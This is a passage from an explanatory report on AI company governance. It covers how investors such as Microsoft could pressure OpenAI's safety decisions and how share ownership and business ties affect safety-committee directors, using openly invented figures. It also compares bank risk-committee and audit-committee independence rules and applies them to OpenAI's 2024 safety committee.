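Computing supply was one source of pressure. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier for several years, while OpenAI's need for computing grew rapidly. The CMA concluded that this gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure", which might weaken OpenAI's incentive to act independently. Safety testing needs computing too. If a safety committee asks for another month of tests, a supplier that wants the launch to go ahead has little reason to provide it quickly.

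Microsoft also had to consent to some of OpenAI's decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the court filings, listed "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. These included changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution. Microsoft had put in 85 per cent, so it had an effective veto. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "Zero voting rights" on the board, but that OpenAI could not become a public benefit corporation without Microsoft's approval. The CMA considered most such rights to be normal protections for an investor, and a veto over a merger is very different from a veto over a safety test. But an investor whose consent the company will soon badly need is in a strong position to complain about a delay.

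Funding can also have conditions. According to Murati's notes from 2022, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach this target to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. A safety committee that delayed a product in such a year would put both the product's sales and the investment at risk. In 2025, a funding round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investor, depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of the year, which made Microsoft's consent even more valuable.

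Lastly, investors can talk directly to executives. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Two months later, when OpenAI was preparing to charge for it, Altman texted Nadella to ask whether he had "any preference on when we do it". Nadella replied that sooner was best. The directors did not need to approve this decision about payment, but the investor was better informed about the product than two of the people responsible for overseeing the company. Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft may in future have one there for every ten OpenAI employees. That many employees would probably hear about a delay before any observer did.

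The CMA was studying commercial policy, and the published parts of its decision contain no example of Microsoft pressing OpenAI to weaken or skip a safety measure. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how much to spend on safety work. The CMA also listed cases in which OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests, such as by finding new investors and other suppliers of computing. So there is fairly strong evidence that Microsoft could have influenced a safety decision, but little evidence that it did.

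### Microsoft's position now

Microsoft and OpenAI depend on each other less than they did. In October 2025 OpenAI put Microsoft's stake in the operating company at roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, though later fundraising may have reduced it. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that this stake was larger than the OpenAI Foundation's, but the foundation still appoints the directors.

Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, Fortune reported, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. The companies loosened the arrangement again in 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, GeekWire reported. Even so, OpenAI told prospective investors that year that Microsoft was responsible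 for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*.

Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. An independent panel must now verify that declaration, and Microsoft keeps its licence even to models that qualify as AGI. The board has lost some power over its largest investor, but Microsoft also has less reason to lobby directors about the declaration.

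The restructuring also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, Smith had projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion invested. Microsoft's gains can now rise indefinitely with OpenAI's value, so it may have more to lose from a delay that lets a competitor get ahead.

### The case for letting investors in

An investor like Microsoft has good reasons to want access. It sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, who need to know when products will arrive, and in November 2023 it had to reassure them with almost no warning. It also took a serious risk. Nadella testified that Microsoft diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams, that it could not afford to build a second supercomputer for itself, and that the investment could have returned nothing.

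Investors may also have information that the committee needs. Microsoft trains models and runs data centres that OpenAI's models use, so its engineers might notice that a proposed security fix would fail under heavy traffic. Microsoft might also argue for caution, because selling a dangerous model through its cloud would damage its reputation.

But early warning requires only a telephone call once the committee has decided. The committee can ask for an engineer's advice on a particular problem without sending her the rest of the papers. Investors can protect their capital with a veto over mergers or new shares, without hearing directors argue about a test result. A retired chair of a listed company took a similar view in a letter Meyer published, which said that meetings with customers on a set topic for a set time are fine, but that customers should not sit in on "candid, serious and confidential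 discussions".

### Would it help to send observers out?

Asking an investor's observers to leave safety sessions, and not giving them the papers for those sessions, would somewhat reduce its influence. Directors could discuss a bad result without wondering how an investor that is also their largest supplier would react. The investor would also learn of a delay only after the decision, when it could complain but not influence the vote. The downside is small, and observers would lose nothing they need.

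Sending an investor's observer out of the meeting would not have changed what happened in November 2023, when there was no observer. It also would not keep a delay secret for long. If a committee votes on Thursday to hold a model back for six weeks, the company has to tell its cloud supplier, perhaps by Monday, that it won't need the launch capacity. The investor's chief executive can then call the developer's chief executive, who may ask the committee to reconsider and remind it that the next funding round closes in a month.

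Reducing this kind of influence requires changing contracts more than changing who holds board seats. A developer with several computing suppliers can risk displeasing one of them, and OpenAI has moved toward using several, though for commercial reasons. The chair could also require executives to disclose to the committee any contact with an investor about the timing of a release under review. And a supply or funding agreement could state that a delay ordered by the committee doesn't breach any commitment or count against a revenue target. Investors might well refuse such a term, or charge for it, because they would bear the cost of delays they had no right to contest.

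## Does owning shares or doing business with the company compromise a director?

A director can gain from a release without working for the company or representing an investor. Many companies deliberately create this interest by paying directors partly in shares. A director who receives only a fixed fee earns the same whether the company thrives or slowly declines, so owning shares gives her more financial reason to fight a bad merger. Anthropic describes share-based pay as one way ordinary corporate governance makes directors accountable to stockholders.

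Directors with nothing at stake may do damage too. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that warns of a "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The paper raises the concern that such guardians can harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. For example, a safety committee might hold a model back for three months over a fault that engineers could fix in a week, and customers might move to a less careful competitor.

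Shares give directors a worse incentive when much of the harm would fall on outsiders. Customers and suppliers can demand better terms or go elsewhere, but Anthropic points out that the general public has no contract with an AI company and so cannot charge it for a risk.

### A release with a 1 per cent chance of disaster

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI company is worth $500 billion. Releasing a model now instead of after a delay would earn its shareholders an extra $10 billion. But the model has a fault that might cause a disaster costing $2 trillion, and the delay would give engineers time to fix it. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so they would bear at most $500 billion of the cost, and other people would bear at least $1.5 trillion.

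Releasing now benefits shareholders on average if the chance of disaster is below 2 per cent, because they would gain $10 billion from the release and lose $500 billion in a disaster. Society as a whole would lose $2 trillion in a disaster, so it benefits only if the chance is below 0.5 per cent. Between those two figures, shareholders gain on average from a release that makes society worse off. The table gives the expected gain or loss from releasing now, including for a director who owns 0.01 per cent of the shares.

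| Chance of disaster | Shareholders | Society as a whole | Director with 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | +$8.75 billion | +$5 billion | +$875,000 |
| 1% | +$5 billion | −$10 billion | +$500,000 |
| 3% | −$5 billion | −$50 billion | −$500,000 |

At 1 per cent, the director gains an expected $500,000 by approving the release. That is only 1 per cent of her $50 million holding, and the share price may move by more than that in a day. She is unlikely to approve something she believes is dangerous for that sum. But in practice nobody could tell her that the chance was 1 per cent. She might hear 0.3 per cent from one team and 3 per cent from another, and have to decide which to believe. Her shares give her a reason to prefer the lower estimate, and she may not notice their influence.

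The result assumes that only shareholders gain from an early release, which favours delay. Suppose the model also speeds up medical research, and customers and patients gain $30 billion from having it sooner. Society's gain is then $40 billion, its limit rises to 2 per cent, and the conflict disappears. If outsiders gained even more, a director with shares would be too cautious. So owning shares distorts the decision towards release only if outsiders bear a larger proportion of the harm than they receive of the benefit. That seems likely for the worst disasters, whose cost could be many times the value of the company.

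### Fear of ruin, wider investments and reappointment

Someone who owns a lot of shares also has a lot to lose. Suppose the director with $50 million in shares has only $5 million elsewhere. If she approves the release, she earns $1 million unless there is a disaster, in which case she loses the whole holding. If every doubling of her wealth matters equally to her, as economists often assume, she will vote against the release when the chance of disaster is above about 0.75 per cent. At 1 per cent she would vote for the delay, even though the release would raise the value of her shares on average.

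This is a serious reply, but it works only up to a point, because a director can't lose more than everything she has. If the disaster would cost $20 trillion instead of $2 trillion, society's limit falls to 0.05 per cent while hers stays at 0.75 per cent. A director with $1 billion in other investments would have much less to fear, so her limit would be close to 2 per cent. Researchers have studied similar incentives among bank executives who own shares.

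Diversified investors have a different reason for caution. A pension fund that owns a small part of every listed company loses money when one company causes a disaster that harms the others. If those companies bore a third of the outsiders' $1.5 trillion loss, such investors would count $1 trillion in total losses and want the chance of disaster to be below 1 per cent. They would be more cautious still if some of the $10 billion gain came from a competitor they also owned. Their limit is still twice society's, because injuries to people and damage to uninsured homes don't reduce the value of their shares. A director paid mostly in one company's shares is not diversified in this way.

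A director without shares may still want to keep her seat. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year in cash and hopes to serve for six more years, for a total of $1.8 million. If voting for a delay makes her 30 percentage points more likely to lose the seat, her expected loss is $540,000. That is slightly more than the director with shares would give up by voting the same way.

Even a committee whose members own no shares would work among people who do. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the influence of shareholders but left themselves open to pressure from "superstakeholders", who have large stakes in the companies' future profits. It argues that AI start-ups are especially vulnerable because they depend on scarce talent and on big technology companies' resources. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees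 showed how strong that pressure can be, though money was only one of their reasons for wanting Altman back.

### OpenAI's former rule on stakes

OpenAI once restricted directors who had a financial stake in the company. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission, including any payouts to investors and employees.

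OpenAI had eight directors then, so at most three could have held stakes. Read literally, the rule would have stopped any who did from voting on the release of a risky model, since profit and safety could nearly always conflict there. It also settled in advance who could vote, so directors did not have to accuse a colleague of bias during an argument about a launch.

The rule's main weakness was that it covered only stakes in the partnership. A chief executive who owned no stake could vote on everything, and so could a director whose own company bought OpenAI's products. It was also not entirely clear what counted as a stake. One of the first investors was the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who was also a director. He presumably would not have kept the foundation's returns, but he might have cared about them, and OpenAI did not explain whether such an interest counted.

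OpenAI has since replaced the partnership's capped returns with ordinary shares, and its description of the new structure contains no such rule. Instead, the safety committee's members have a duty to consider only the mission in everything they do in that role. A member who owns shares can therefore vote, which the old rule prevented, but she must consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed that the attorneys general recognized that the interests of shareholders and the public conflict on safety, but regretted that the duty does not explicitly extend to matters such as lobbying. A director could therefore still weigh the stockholders' profits when deciding whether OpenAI should oppose a safety law.

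According to OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 per cent of the operating company, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed. In the invented example, an owner with that stake would gain an expected $1.3 billion from releasing the model at a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The directors can't keep this money, but they might sincerely think of the good it could do. The foundation also has a warrant that gives it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Because the warrant pays nothing for modest growth, it tends to favour taking risks. The duty to consider only the mission helps, though a director could argue that a richer foundation serves the mission too.

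### Directors whose companies deal with OpenAI

OpenAI describes all ten of the foundation's directors other than Altman as independent. Under the California attorney general's conditions for the restructuring, an independent director of the operating company must not be an employee, but the company's own board decides whether she has any relationship or interest that could compromise her. The OpenAI Files, a project by two watchdog groups, questioned the independence of Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, because each ran a business that was a customer of OpenAI or could benefit from its commercial activity.

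These ties differ in how much they matter for a safety decision. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. A delay to a model would probably do Sierra little harm, since its competitors would have to wait too. The bigger problem is that Sierra, as a customer, may need the company's goodwill. If Sierra wanted a lower price or early access to a model, it would be asking a company whose chief executive Taylor is supposed to supervise.

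D'Angelo's company, Quora, owns Poe, an app that gives people access to chatbots from several developers. Poe depends on OpenAI's models but also competes with ChatGPT. Delaying a new model might hurt Poe if it wanted to offer the model, or help Poe if the model would have drawn users to ChatGPT. The possible benefit creates an unusual problem for D'Angelo, who has been on the safety committee since it began. If he called for a delay because of an alarming test result, an executive could dismiss his sincere warning as a competitor's tactic.

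Ogunlesi runs Global Infrastructure Partners, whose investments include data centres. He may well gain from the growth of AI, but delaying one model by two months would hardly change demand for data centres, which take years to plan and build. His role at the firm would matter much more if the board were choosing a data centre supplier.

### Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps

Anthropic created a board seat in 2023 for the investors in its third major funding round and later ones, so that the board would hear their views directly. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, held it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes her powers shortly before the company's stock market listing. The holders of preferred shares elected her as one of seven directors. Unless she approved certain issues of new shares, such as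 those for an employee option plan, they triggered protections against dilution for some existing shareholders. The company's certificate of incorporation gave her no other special power, though a confidential agreement with investors may have given her more.

Razavi's conflict was at least obvious, since everyone on the board knew whom she represented. Venture capital partners also usually receive part of their fund's profits, so she may have had more to gain from a high share price than a director paid in a few shares. That would make her a poor choice for a safety committee. But on the full board she had one vote in seven, and a full board benefits from having someone who can explain how a delay would affect the next funding round.

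Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, states that a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes for directors whom the trust does not elect, so investors will probably no longer be able to fill a board seat on their own. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, which rise and fall in value like the others, so they still have a financial interest in model releases but no say in who sits on the board.

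Jay Kreps's case is less clear. When the trust appointed him to Anthropic's board, he was chief executive of Confluent, a data-streaming company he had co-founded. IBM completed its purchase of Confluent in March 2026 (IBM, 2026). Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, dates Kreps's departure from the board to 22 May but gives no reason for it. The LessWrong account offers only a guess, that it was "presumably due to a conflict of interest".

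The guess is reasonable because IBM sells AI products to large companies, as Anthropic does, and MEA Tech Watch's *Confluent Makes It Easier to Build and Secure Real-Time AI at Scale* reports that Confluent's software supports Anthropic's models. But he may have resigned because he was busy after the sale or had had enough after two years on the board, so his resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic enforces strict rules on business ties.

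On 14 April, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority of the board. Kreps left less than six weeks later and, whatever his reason, his departure ended that majority. The board then had three directors from the trust and three elected by stockholders, and his seat was still empty in early October. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. So if Kreps did leave to avoid a conflict, he also increased the power of an executive with a larger one, at least until the trust filled the seat.

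### When recusal fails

Recusal works well for narrow, occasional conflicts. If OpenAI's board had to approve a contract with Sierra, Taylor could briefly leave the meeting, and the other directors would not need his input to decide.

Recusal works badly for safety committee members who own shares, because nearly every decision the committee makes could affect the share price. Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most of its day-to-day decisions. A full board spends much of its time on decisions like those, but a safety committee exists largely to handle the cases where the two do conflict. A member who stepped out whenever a decision could affect a release would hardly ever vote, and if three of four members owned shares, the fourth would decide alone.

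Delaware's conflict rules might not require a director to recuse herself from a safety decision, even if she owns $50 million in shares, because the other stockholders would gain in the same way. A company that wants directors who own shares to recuse themselves from safety decisions has to write a stricter rule, as OpenAI did in 2019.

Business ties can also create conflicts that the other members may be unable to detect. Suppose a director's own company is secretly planning a product that OpenAI's next model would make obsolete. She knows that delaying the model would help her, but she can't tell the committee why without revealing the plan. She could leave the discussion without giving a reason, though the others might guess a lot from that, or she could stay and try to be fair. Neither option is satisfactory, and if this happens often, she should probably give up her seat.

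Directors sometimes resign when two roles overlap too much. *Anthropic CPO exits Figma board as AI firm enters design space* (Mishra, 2026) reports that Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, left the board of the design software company Figma on 14 April 2026, three days before Anthropic launched its own design tool. Leaving the room for a few agenda items would hardly have been enough, since Figma's directors could not have discussed the company's future without discussing a competitor like Anthropic.

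A conflict of interest can also become impossible to manage because the public doesn't accept the safeguards. Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a British government research agency. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the safeguards had been in place for five days when he quit as chair, and members of Parliament wanted to know how anyone had cleared the conflict. ARIA is not a company board, but a safety committee also needs outsiders to trust its decisions.

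### Disclosure, sale, cash, delayed pay and bans

Disclosure is the easiest remedy but also the weakest, because it lets outsiders judge a director's vote in light of her interests without changing those interests. American securities law requires listed companies to publish their directors' shareholdings, but a private company such as OpenAI generally doesn't have to. For small ties, such as a director whose firm pays for a few hundred ChatGPT accounts, disclosure is probably enough.

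Selling the shares removes the stake, but the timing is difficult. A committee member who sells just after reading a bad test result may be trading on inside information, and even an innocent sale could alarm anyone who heard about it. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell without its consent. The best time to sell is therefore before she joins the committee. If that is impossible, she can commit in advance to selling on fixed dates. A blind trust, in which somebody else manages her investments without telling her what they are, would do little good at first, because she would remember which shares she put in it.

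Paying committee members in cash stops the problem from returning. It would cost a large AI company almost nothing, and other directors could still receive shares and argue for the stockholders. A member paid in cash may care too little about the cost of delay, as the Ben & Jerry's argument suggests, but every executive who came before the committee would tell her about it. Cash also does nothing about her wish to be reappointed. A single fixed term would address that better, because she could not serve a second.

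The effect of delayed pay depends on whether the company delays shares or cash. A director who can't sell her shares for five years has less reason to approve a launch for a brief rise in the share price, and more reason to worry about faults that appear later. But her shares can still only fall to zero, so in the example her limit stays at about 2 per cent. If the company instead owes her $1 million in cash and could not pay it after a disaster, a release with a 1 per cent chance of disaster costs her an expected $10,000 and earns her nothing, so she has a slight financial reason to be careful.

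A company could go further and cancel the delayed pay after any serious safety incident. This would make members more cautious before a release, but it might make them less honest afterwards. If a model leaked customers' data and the committee had to decide whether the incident was "serious", every member would lose money by saying yes. Someone outside the committee would have to make that decision.

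Barring people with financial ties to the company from the committee is the most reliable remedy, but how much expertise the committee loses depends on which ties are barred. A ban on owning the company's shares excludes few people permanently, because candidates can sell them. A ban on running a customer or competitor excludes more, since nobody will sell her company to join a committee, but the committee can still recruit AI safety experts who don't run such companies. University researchers are harder to classify. A professor may own no shares, but if the company gives her laboratory $2 million a year, the salaries of four of her students may depend on its goodwill.

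## What do the rules for bank risk committees and audit committees require?

Regulators have set very different rules on which ties disqualify a director from overseeing a bank's risks or a listed company's accounts. One American rule appears to let a bank's chief executive sit on its risk committee, while another bars a director from a listed company's audit committee if she accepts even one consulting fee from the company.

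### Why regulators wanted these committees

Banks mostly lend other people's money, so when a bank takes too much risk, its depositors, creditors and sometimes taxpayers bear part of the loss. Many bank boards failed to notice such risks before the 2008 financial crisis. At Lehman Brothers, the board's finance and risk committee met only twice in 2007, the year before the bank collapsed. In 2010, the Basel Committee, through which bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, issued new principles. CLMR's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Releases Principles For Enhancing Corporate Governance* describes them as a response to "fundamental deficiencies" that the crisis had exposed. Also in 2010, the US Congress told the Federal Reserve to make large banks set up risk committees, and the EU adopted a similar rule in 2013.

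Congress had already tightened the rules for audit committees in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to bar stock exchanges from listing a company unless every member of its audit committee is independent. The SEC did this in Rule 10A-3, adopted in 2003. In both cases, lawmakers worried that executives would hide bad news from the board or play it down, which is also a common worry about AI safety.

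### Who may sit on them

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY applies to the parent companies of American banks once they have $50 billion in assets. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) covers companies with at least $100 billion, and *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) sets the same committee membership rules for those with between $50 billion and $100 billion.

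The EU's rule is Article 76 of its Capital Requirements Directive, which member states must write into national law for their significant banks. Smaller banks can get permission to combine the risk and audit committees. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, expects the smallest banks will probably need neither a separate risk committee nor a combined one.

The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which replaced the 2010 version, is only guidance. National authorities should apply the principles as they see fit, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023).

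| | Regulation YY (US banks) | Basel principles | EU Article 76 | US audit committee rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent members | The chair | A majority | No minimum | All |
| Chair | An independent director | An independent director who chairs neither the board nor another committee | Any member | Any member |
| Executives as members | Yes, but not as chair | Yes, in a minority | No | No |
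| Past employment | Chair: none in the past three years | No fixed period | Does not count | Does not count, but exchanges require a three-year gap |
| Fees for other work | Chair: up to $120,000 a year | Count if they impair judgment | Do not count | None |
| Family | Chair: no close relative who was an executive officer in the past three years | Counts if it impairs judgment | Does not count | Fees to a spouse, a minor child or a child at home count |
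| Large shareholding | Chair: acceptable in itself | Counts if it impairs judgment | Does not count | Disqualifies anyone who controls the company |
| Binding | Yes | No | Yes, through national law | Yes, for listed companies |

Regulation YY requires only the chair of a bank's risk committee to be independent. The rule does call for "an independent committee of the board", but "independent" here probably means separate from the board's other committees, because the same clause makes risk management the committee's "sole and exclusive function". Mondaq's *The Fed Inserts Itself into Corporate Governance Above State Corporate Law* reports that the Fed encouraged companies to include additional independent directors when it proposed the rule, which would have made little sense if all members already had to be independent. Mondaq adds that the Fed borrowed heavily from the rules for audit committees.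 It left out their ban on executives, so on the wording alone a bank could fill every seat except the chair's with its own managers.

The Basel principles call for a majority of independent members. According to Better Regulation's *Summary of existing principles and guidance* (2018), they also call for an independent non-executive to chair the risk committee. The BIS defines an independent director broadly, as someone who has no management responsibilities and is free of "any other undue influence, internal or external, political or ownership" that would impede objective judgment. That could cover a large loan, an old friendship or a job with the main shareholder, but someone has to decide when influence is undue. A bank's supervisor can challenge the bank's decision, whereas an AI company that adopted the same definition would mostly decide for itself whether its directors are independent.

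Article 76, in the *Prudential Supervision* part of the directive, is much narrower. It requires that members of the risk committee perform no executive function in the bank. A chief executive could therefore join immediately after retiring, and so could the head of the bank's largest borrower. In 2021 the EBA partly filled this gap with guidelines asking the most important banks to have a majority of independent members and an independent chair. The directive is stricter than Regulation YY about expertise, since it requires all members to have "appropriate knowledge, skills and expertise". Regulation YY requires only one member with experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

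The audit committee rule is the strictest about money. American stock exchanges generally let an independent director earn up to $120,000 a year from the company for other work, and Regulation YY relies on the exchanges' independence tests for the chair of a bank's risk committee. Under Rule 10A-3, an audit committee member can earn nothing from the company beyond her pay as a director. A professor with a $50,000 consulting contract with a bank could therefore chair its risk committee but not sit on its audit committee.

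Rule 10A-3 also excludes people affiliated with the company, meaning that they control it, it controls them, or the same owner controls both. Executives of an affiliated company count as affiliated too. Someone who owns 10 per cent or less of the voting shares and is not an executive officer does not count as affiliated. For someone who owns more than 10 per cent, it depends on whether they can actually direct the company's management and policies. A controlled company may skip some of an exchange's independence rules, but it must still follow Rule 10A-3.

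Banks and listed companies must also follow rules that overlap with these. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, bars large customers from the audit committees of bigger banks if losing their business would probably do the bank serious financial harm. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, noted in its review of bank risk governance that definitions of independence often differ across jurisdictions. An AI company's promise to "follow the standard for banks" is therefore vague unless the company specifies which standard it means.

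None of the four rules would cover a director who simply owns a lot of shares. Ruth Hall, the hypothetical professor whose shares are worth more than her house, passes them all because she received the shares as pay for being a director and owns far too few to control the company. A safety committee would need another rule to cover a holding like hers.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The membership rules for bank committees have hardly changed since the start of 2025. In July 2026, the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* (2026) still listed the $50 billion and $100 billion thresholds, and Lexaris' *12 CFR Part 252*, an unofficial copy from September, contains the same test for the chair. The Basel Committee marks its 2015 principles as current. The EU amended its directive in 2024, but EU Monitor's *Amendments to Directive 2013/36/EU* (2024) does not list risk committee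 membership among the subjects covered, which include supervisory powers, sanctions and foreign banks' branches.

Regulators have been more interested in which banks their rules should cover. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December 2026 that the Fed was drafting a proposal to index its fixed-dollar thresholds, which could in time exempt some banks from the risk committee rule. The OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, proposed a much larger change, raising the threshold for its governance guidelines from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, which would leave only a handful of American banks covered. Those guidelines require little independence anyway. *Banking Regulation 2025* (O'Keefe, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) explains that a board must have at least two independent directors but does not need an independent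 chair.

The FDIC adjusted its thresholds for audits and internal controls in November 2025. Mondres (2026) welcomed the change on behalf of the American Bankers Association in *End the static around bank asset thresholds*, arguing that fixed thresholds gradually come to cover banks whose risks have not grown. Mondres also calls asset thresholds a poor measure of risk even when regulators update them. They would probably be an even poorer measure for AI developers, since a company with few assets could train a dangerous model on rented computers.

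### Applying the rules to OpenAI's first committee

OpenAI's safety committee had five directors in June 2024, after Paul Nakasone joined. None of these rules applied to it, because OpenAI was neither a bank nor a listed company, but the committee is a useful case for testing them.

The table also includes Clara Benn, a hypothetical director who runs the cloud division of one of the AI company's investors. The investor owns 27 per cent of the AI company's voting shares and sells it $4 billion of computing a year. The investor's revenue is $245 billion, about the same as Microsoft's in 2024.

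| | Regulation YY | Basel principles | EU Article 76 | US audit committee rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Member, not chair | Member, not chair | No | No |
| Bret Taylor | Member; chair unclear | Member, not chair | Yes | Probably |
| Adam D'Angelo | Member; chair unclear | Member; chair unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Nicole Seligman | Member or chair | Member or chair | Yes | Yes |
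| Paul Nakasone | Member or chair | Member or chair | Yes | Yes |
| Clara Benn | Member; perhaps chair | Member, probably not chair | Yes | Unclear |

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could have kept his vote under the American bank rule (Regulation YY) and the Basel principles. The audit committee rule would have excluded him however small his salary was, because it sets no minimum for a disqualifying payment. All four rules allow only directors as members, so they would have excluded the five senior employees who also sat on the committee and knew the most about OpenAI's safety testing.

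The answers for Seligman and Nakasone assume that they had no undisclosed business with OpenAI. OpenAI said at the time that its independent directors held no equity in it, so large shareholdings were not an issue for any of the four outsiders.

Taylor is harder to classify because he was the chair and his company, Sierra, had business ties to OpenAI. Under Regulation YY, he would have had to pass a stock exchange's test of independence, and the two main American exchanges measure business ties differently. Under the New York Stock Exchange's test, he would have failed if Sierra had paid OpenAI more than $1 million in a year or 2 per cent of Sierra's own revenue, whichever was higher. Nasdaq's limit is 5 per cent of the recipient's revenue. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was reportedly about $3.7 billion, so Taylor would have failed only if Sierra had paid it more than about $185 million, which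 is implausible for a company founded the year before.

Taylor clearly passes Nasdaq's limit, but it is unclear whether he passes New York's because Sierra's payments to OpenAI are not public. An unlisted bank can use either exchange's standards if it satisfies the Fed, and it would presumably choose the more convenient one. Both exchanges also expect the board to decide whether a director has other ties that matter, so Taylor's fellow directors, including Altman, would have had a say in whether he did. The Basel principles make the calculation unnecessary in Taylor's case because they keep the board's chair from also chairing the risk committee, and he held both positions.

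The same uncertainty applies to D'Angelo, because Quora was also a customer of OpenAI. He was not the chair, so the American bank rule would not have required him to be independent. The Basel principles would have required three of the five members to be independent. Altman would not count, and Seligman and Nakasone apparently would, so at least one of Taylor and D'Angelo would also have had to qualify.

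Both men would probably qualify under the audit committee rule, because it covers payments from the company to the director, whereas Sierra and Quora, as customers, would have paid OpenAI. The public facts don't support a firmer conclusion, since the exchange's own test would still apply. The FDIC's ban on large customers would be unlikely to exclude either of them, because OpenAI could easily have survived losing Sierra or Quora.

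Benn does even better, although she represents the kind of investor that critics of OpenAI worried about. She qualifies under Article 76 because her executive job is at the investor, not the AI company. The New York exchange's limit is 2 per cent of her employer's revenue, or $4.9 billion, and the payments are $4 billion. Nasdaq's limit would be more than $12 billion. A bigger supplier can therefore do more business with the AI company before its employee fails the test. The New York exchange also does not treat even a significant shareholding as a bar in itself. She could therefore chair a committee under Regulation YY unless the other directors decided that her ties were too close.

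The Basel principles would probably not count Benn as independent, since they mention influence through ownership, but she could still be one of the minority of members who are not independent. Under the audit committee rule, her eligibility depends on whether her employer controls the company. Britain's competition authority found that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but did not control it. American securities law has its own definition of control, but if it led to the same conclusion, she could join even the audit committee.

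### How far does the comparison with banks hold?

Bank risk committees are part of a larger system in which supervisors read a bank's internal reports, question its staff and can order it to change. The Federal Reserve expects directors to take an active part in setting the agenda. Before a bank expands into a new business, an effective board typically discusses whether the bank can manage the risks, drawing on the views of independent risk staff and internal auditors. AI companies have outside evaluators and a growing number of legal duties, but few face supervision this intrusive.

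Banks must also hold capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses. Suppose a bank lends $100 billion, using $90 billion from depositors and $10 billion of capital. If the loans lose 4 per cent of their value, shareholders lose $4 billion and depositors lose nothing. The Federal Reserve's stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and the results help determine how much capital it needs. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes to make the tests more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile. AI companies generally don't have to set money aside for the harm their models might do to other people, and it would be hard to say how much they should hold.

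Part of the difficulty is measuring the risk. Some borrowers default every month, so a bank's directors can compare expected losses with actual ones. An AI company might release twenty models without serious harm and then cause a disaster with the next. Its directors would have learned little from the first twenty about how likely the disaster was.

Bank risk committees and AI safety committees also do different work. Under Regulation YY, a bank's risk committee approves and reviews policies, oversees how the bank carries them out and must meet at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to approve individual loans. An AI safety committee may have to decide whether a particular model can launch the following week. Anyone who loses by that decision can easily see the loss and knows who the committee's members are.

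These differences make independent directors more necessary at an AI company. If a bank's risk committee is too friendly with the chief executive, an examiner may still find the problem, and capital may cover the loss if nobody does. If the members of an AI company's safety committee depend on the chief executive, there may be nobody else with the power to stop a release.

But the same differences probably make independent directors less effective at AI companies. A bank director doesn't need to be a trader to ask why losses were twice the forecast or why capital is close to the legal minimum. Supervisors have checked many of the figures, and a director who disagrees with the chief executive can cite the supervisor's likely response. An AI company's directors may have only a chart made by the company's own staff and no agreed threshold for an unacceptable result. If they delay the model and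 nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented a disaster or just cost the company $200 million.

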